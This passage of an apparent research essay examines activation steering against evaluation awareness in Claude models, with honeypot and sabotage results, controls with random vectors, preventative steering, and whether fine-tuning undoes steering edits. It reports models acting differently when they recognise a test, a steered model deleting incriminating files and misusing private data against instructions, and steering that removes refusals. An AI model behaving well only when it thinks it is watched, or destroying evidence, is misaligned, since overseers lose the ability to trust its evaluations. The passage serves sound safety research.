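Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Most of the directions led to misaligned actions in 0% to 5% of the honeypots, and the highest rates were 8% to 9%, where 1% is a single reply. As a control, steering with ten random autoencoder directions of the same length as the other autoencoder directions reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions. In one steered reply, the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should.

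The random directions make it unlikely that just any push of that size causes misbehaviour. They are a weaker control for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers didn't match those vectors' lengths to the others. The researchers also tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbled text. The largest of 14 results also tends to overstate the effect of a typical vector.

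The effect depended on the scenario:

| Scenarios | Unsteered replies that mention testing | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios without any steering. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but has also improved in ways that don't depend on this. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same steering, which fits this conclusion.

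It is less clear whether these vectors removed the model's recognition of a test or only its remarks about it. All of them reduced the remarks, but only some changed the actions. Where the actions stayed good, a vector may have removed the recognition, which would mean that good behaviour didn't depend on recognising the test in those scenarios. It may also have removed only the remarks, in which case the recognition could still have been guiding the actions. Anthropic suggests that some directions relate mainly to saying that a situation is a test and others to recognising it. Applying an independent probe for recognition to later layers while the vector is on would help distinguish these explanations.

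Where steering did change the model's actions, there are several possible explanations. Steering may have removed a belief that kept the model cautious, it may have weakened the model's reasoning, or a vector may have combined test recognition with something about ethics. In a separate set of automated audits, the steered model used private data against its instructions while writing that this broke the rules, so it still represented the rule in that case. Recognizing a test also need not involve scheming, since a scenario that looks like a test may simply remind the model of its principles.

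Evidence from unsteered behaviour is weaker. The researchers used 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot to check whether four of the autoencoder directions predicted misaligned actions when the model didn't mention testing. The directions did only slightly better than chance. They therefore explain little of the natural variation in behaviour, even though steering with them can change behaviour.

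These experiments provide evidence about the internal belief and the steered system's behaviour, but they don't directly measure how the unsteered model behaves in real use. The 8% to 9% figure is therefore evidence that test recognition matters, not an estimate of how often users would see misaligned actions.

Reports on 2026 models give less detail about what steering does. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing directions for test recognition in Claude Mythos increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. Because this account is second-hand, it adds less evidence than the published controls for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

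An investigator model with interpretability tools examined audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored whether recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how much the recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection because a judge can find a plausible link between an internal state and a choice without testing it. Testing the link requires changing the state and comparing the choices, with random vectors as a control.

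### Steering at run time and during training

Removing the steering vector tests whether a change lasts. Steering at run time fails this test by design, because it leaves the weights unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* counts this as an advantage, since an operator can apply, adjust or withdraw the edit immediately. When a model is steered during training, by contrast, its weights adapt while the vector is applied and stay changed after it is removed.

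Chen and colleagues proposed both uses in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and automatically generates replies that show the trait and replies that don't, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the layer where steering works best. Subtracting the vector at run time suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector while the model trains on data that would otherwise teach the trait.

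It may seem odd to add an unwanted trait during training. An example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose the strength of a trait is the sum of what the weights contribute and what the vector contributes, and fitting the training data requires a total of 5:

| Method | Contribution of the weights after training | Trait with the vector on | Trait with the vector off |
|---|---|---|---|
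| Ordinary training | 5 | – | 5 |
| Ordinary training, then subtracting 4 at run time | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Adding 4 during training | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Run-time steering leaves the learned trait in the weights, so the trait returns when the vector is removed. In preventative steering, the vector supplies most of the trait during training, so the weights learn less of it and the trait is weak once the vector is removed. Both methods give a score of 1 in their intended use, but only preventative steering changes the disposition of the unsteered model.

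*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares preventative steering with other methods. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers computed the steering vector from five pairs of prompts, each with one prompt to bring out the unwanted trait and one to suppress it. They added the vector at layer 20 of 28, at every token during fine-tuning, with a strength of 1 or 5, and removed it before use. Across nine set-ups, they measured the unwanted trait and the trait they wanted the model to learn. Measuring both is necessary because a vector could reduce the unwanted trait by preventing the model from learning anything.

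Success with preventative steering wouldn't show that the vector works through the model's own version of the trait. Training changes the weights to reduce output errors. If the vector already makes the outputs fit the data, little error remains to drive a change, whether the vector altered a belief or only overrode the answers. The calculation in the table also assumes that the contributions add up. In a nonlinear model, the weights might learn something that shows only when the vector is present, or only in certain contexts, so the tests after removal have to cover more than the training situations.

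Engineers can also write a steering edit into the weights. For example, they can turn a vector that is the same at every token into a constant that one layer always adds. The edited model then has no separate vector to switch off, and the edit is part of its ordinary disposition. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines how further training affects such an edit. The researchers made five models answer more briefly or stop refusing requests, then applied either supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains on a reward based on people's preferences.

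The results suggest that further training counteracts the edit without erasing it. How much of the steered behaviour disappeared depended on how strongly the training pushed against it. A model could therefore start refusing again with the anti-refusal edit still in its weights. The same paper describes earlier work in which training created other mechanisms for refusal and blocked steering attacks without removing the original direction. This is the reverse of a hidden belief, because the internal change persists after the behaviour it produced goes away. Finding an edit in the weights is therefore no more reliable as a guide to behaviour than a matched output is as a guide to the internal state.

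### Several states with the same output

None of these studies takes several internal states that produce the same output and tests them for hidden differences. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's comparison of vectors comes closest, since it holds vector length constant and finds large differences in detectability. But the vectors probably affected the output differently too, so the results don't show how internal states can differ when the output is the same.

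The forum experiment found hundreds of code-writing vectors that produced nearly the same next-token distribution on one prompt. To test whether steering changes or hides a disposition, a researcher could collect vectors that match this closely and compare their effects on later tokens, answers to indirect questions, responses to challenges, and the readings of probes trained without steering. An internal state from an ordinary prompt with the same next-token distribution would serve as a reference. Repeated samples under a single vector would show how much variation to expect by chance.
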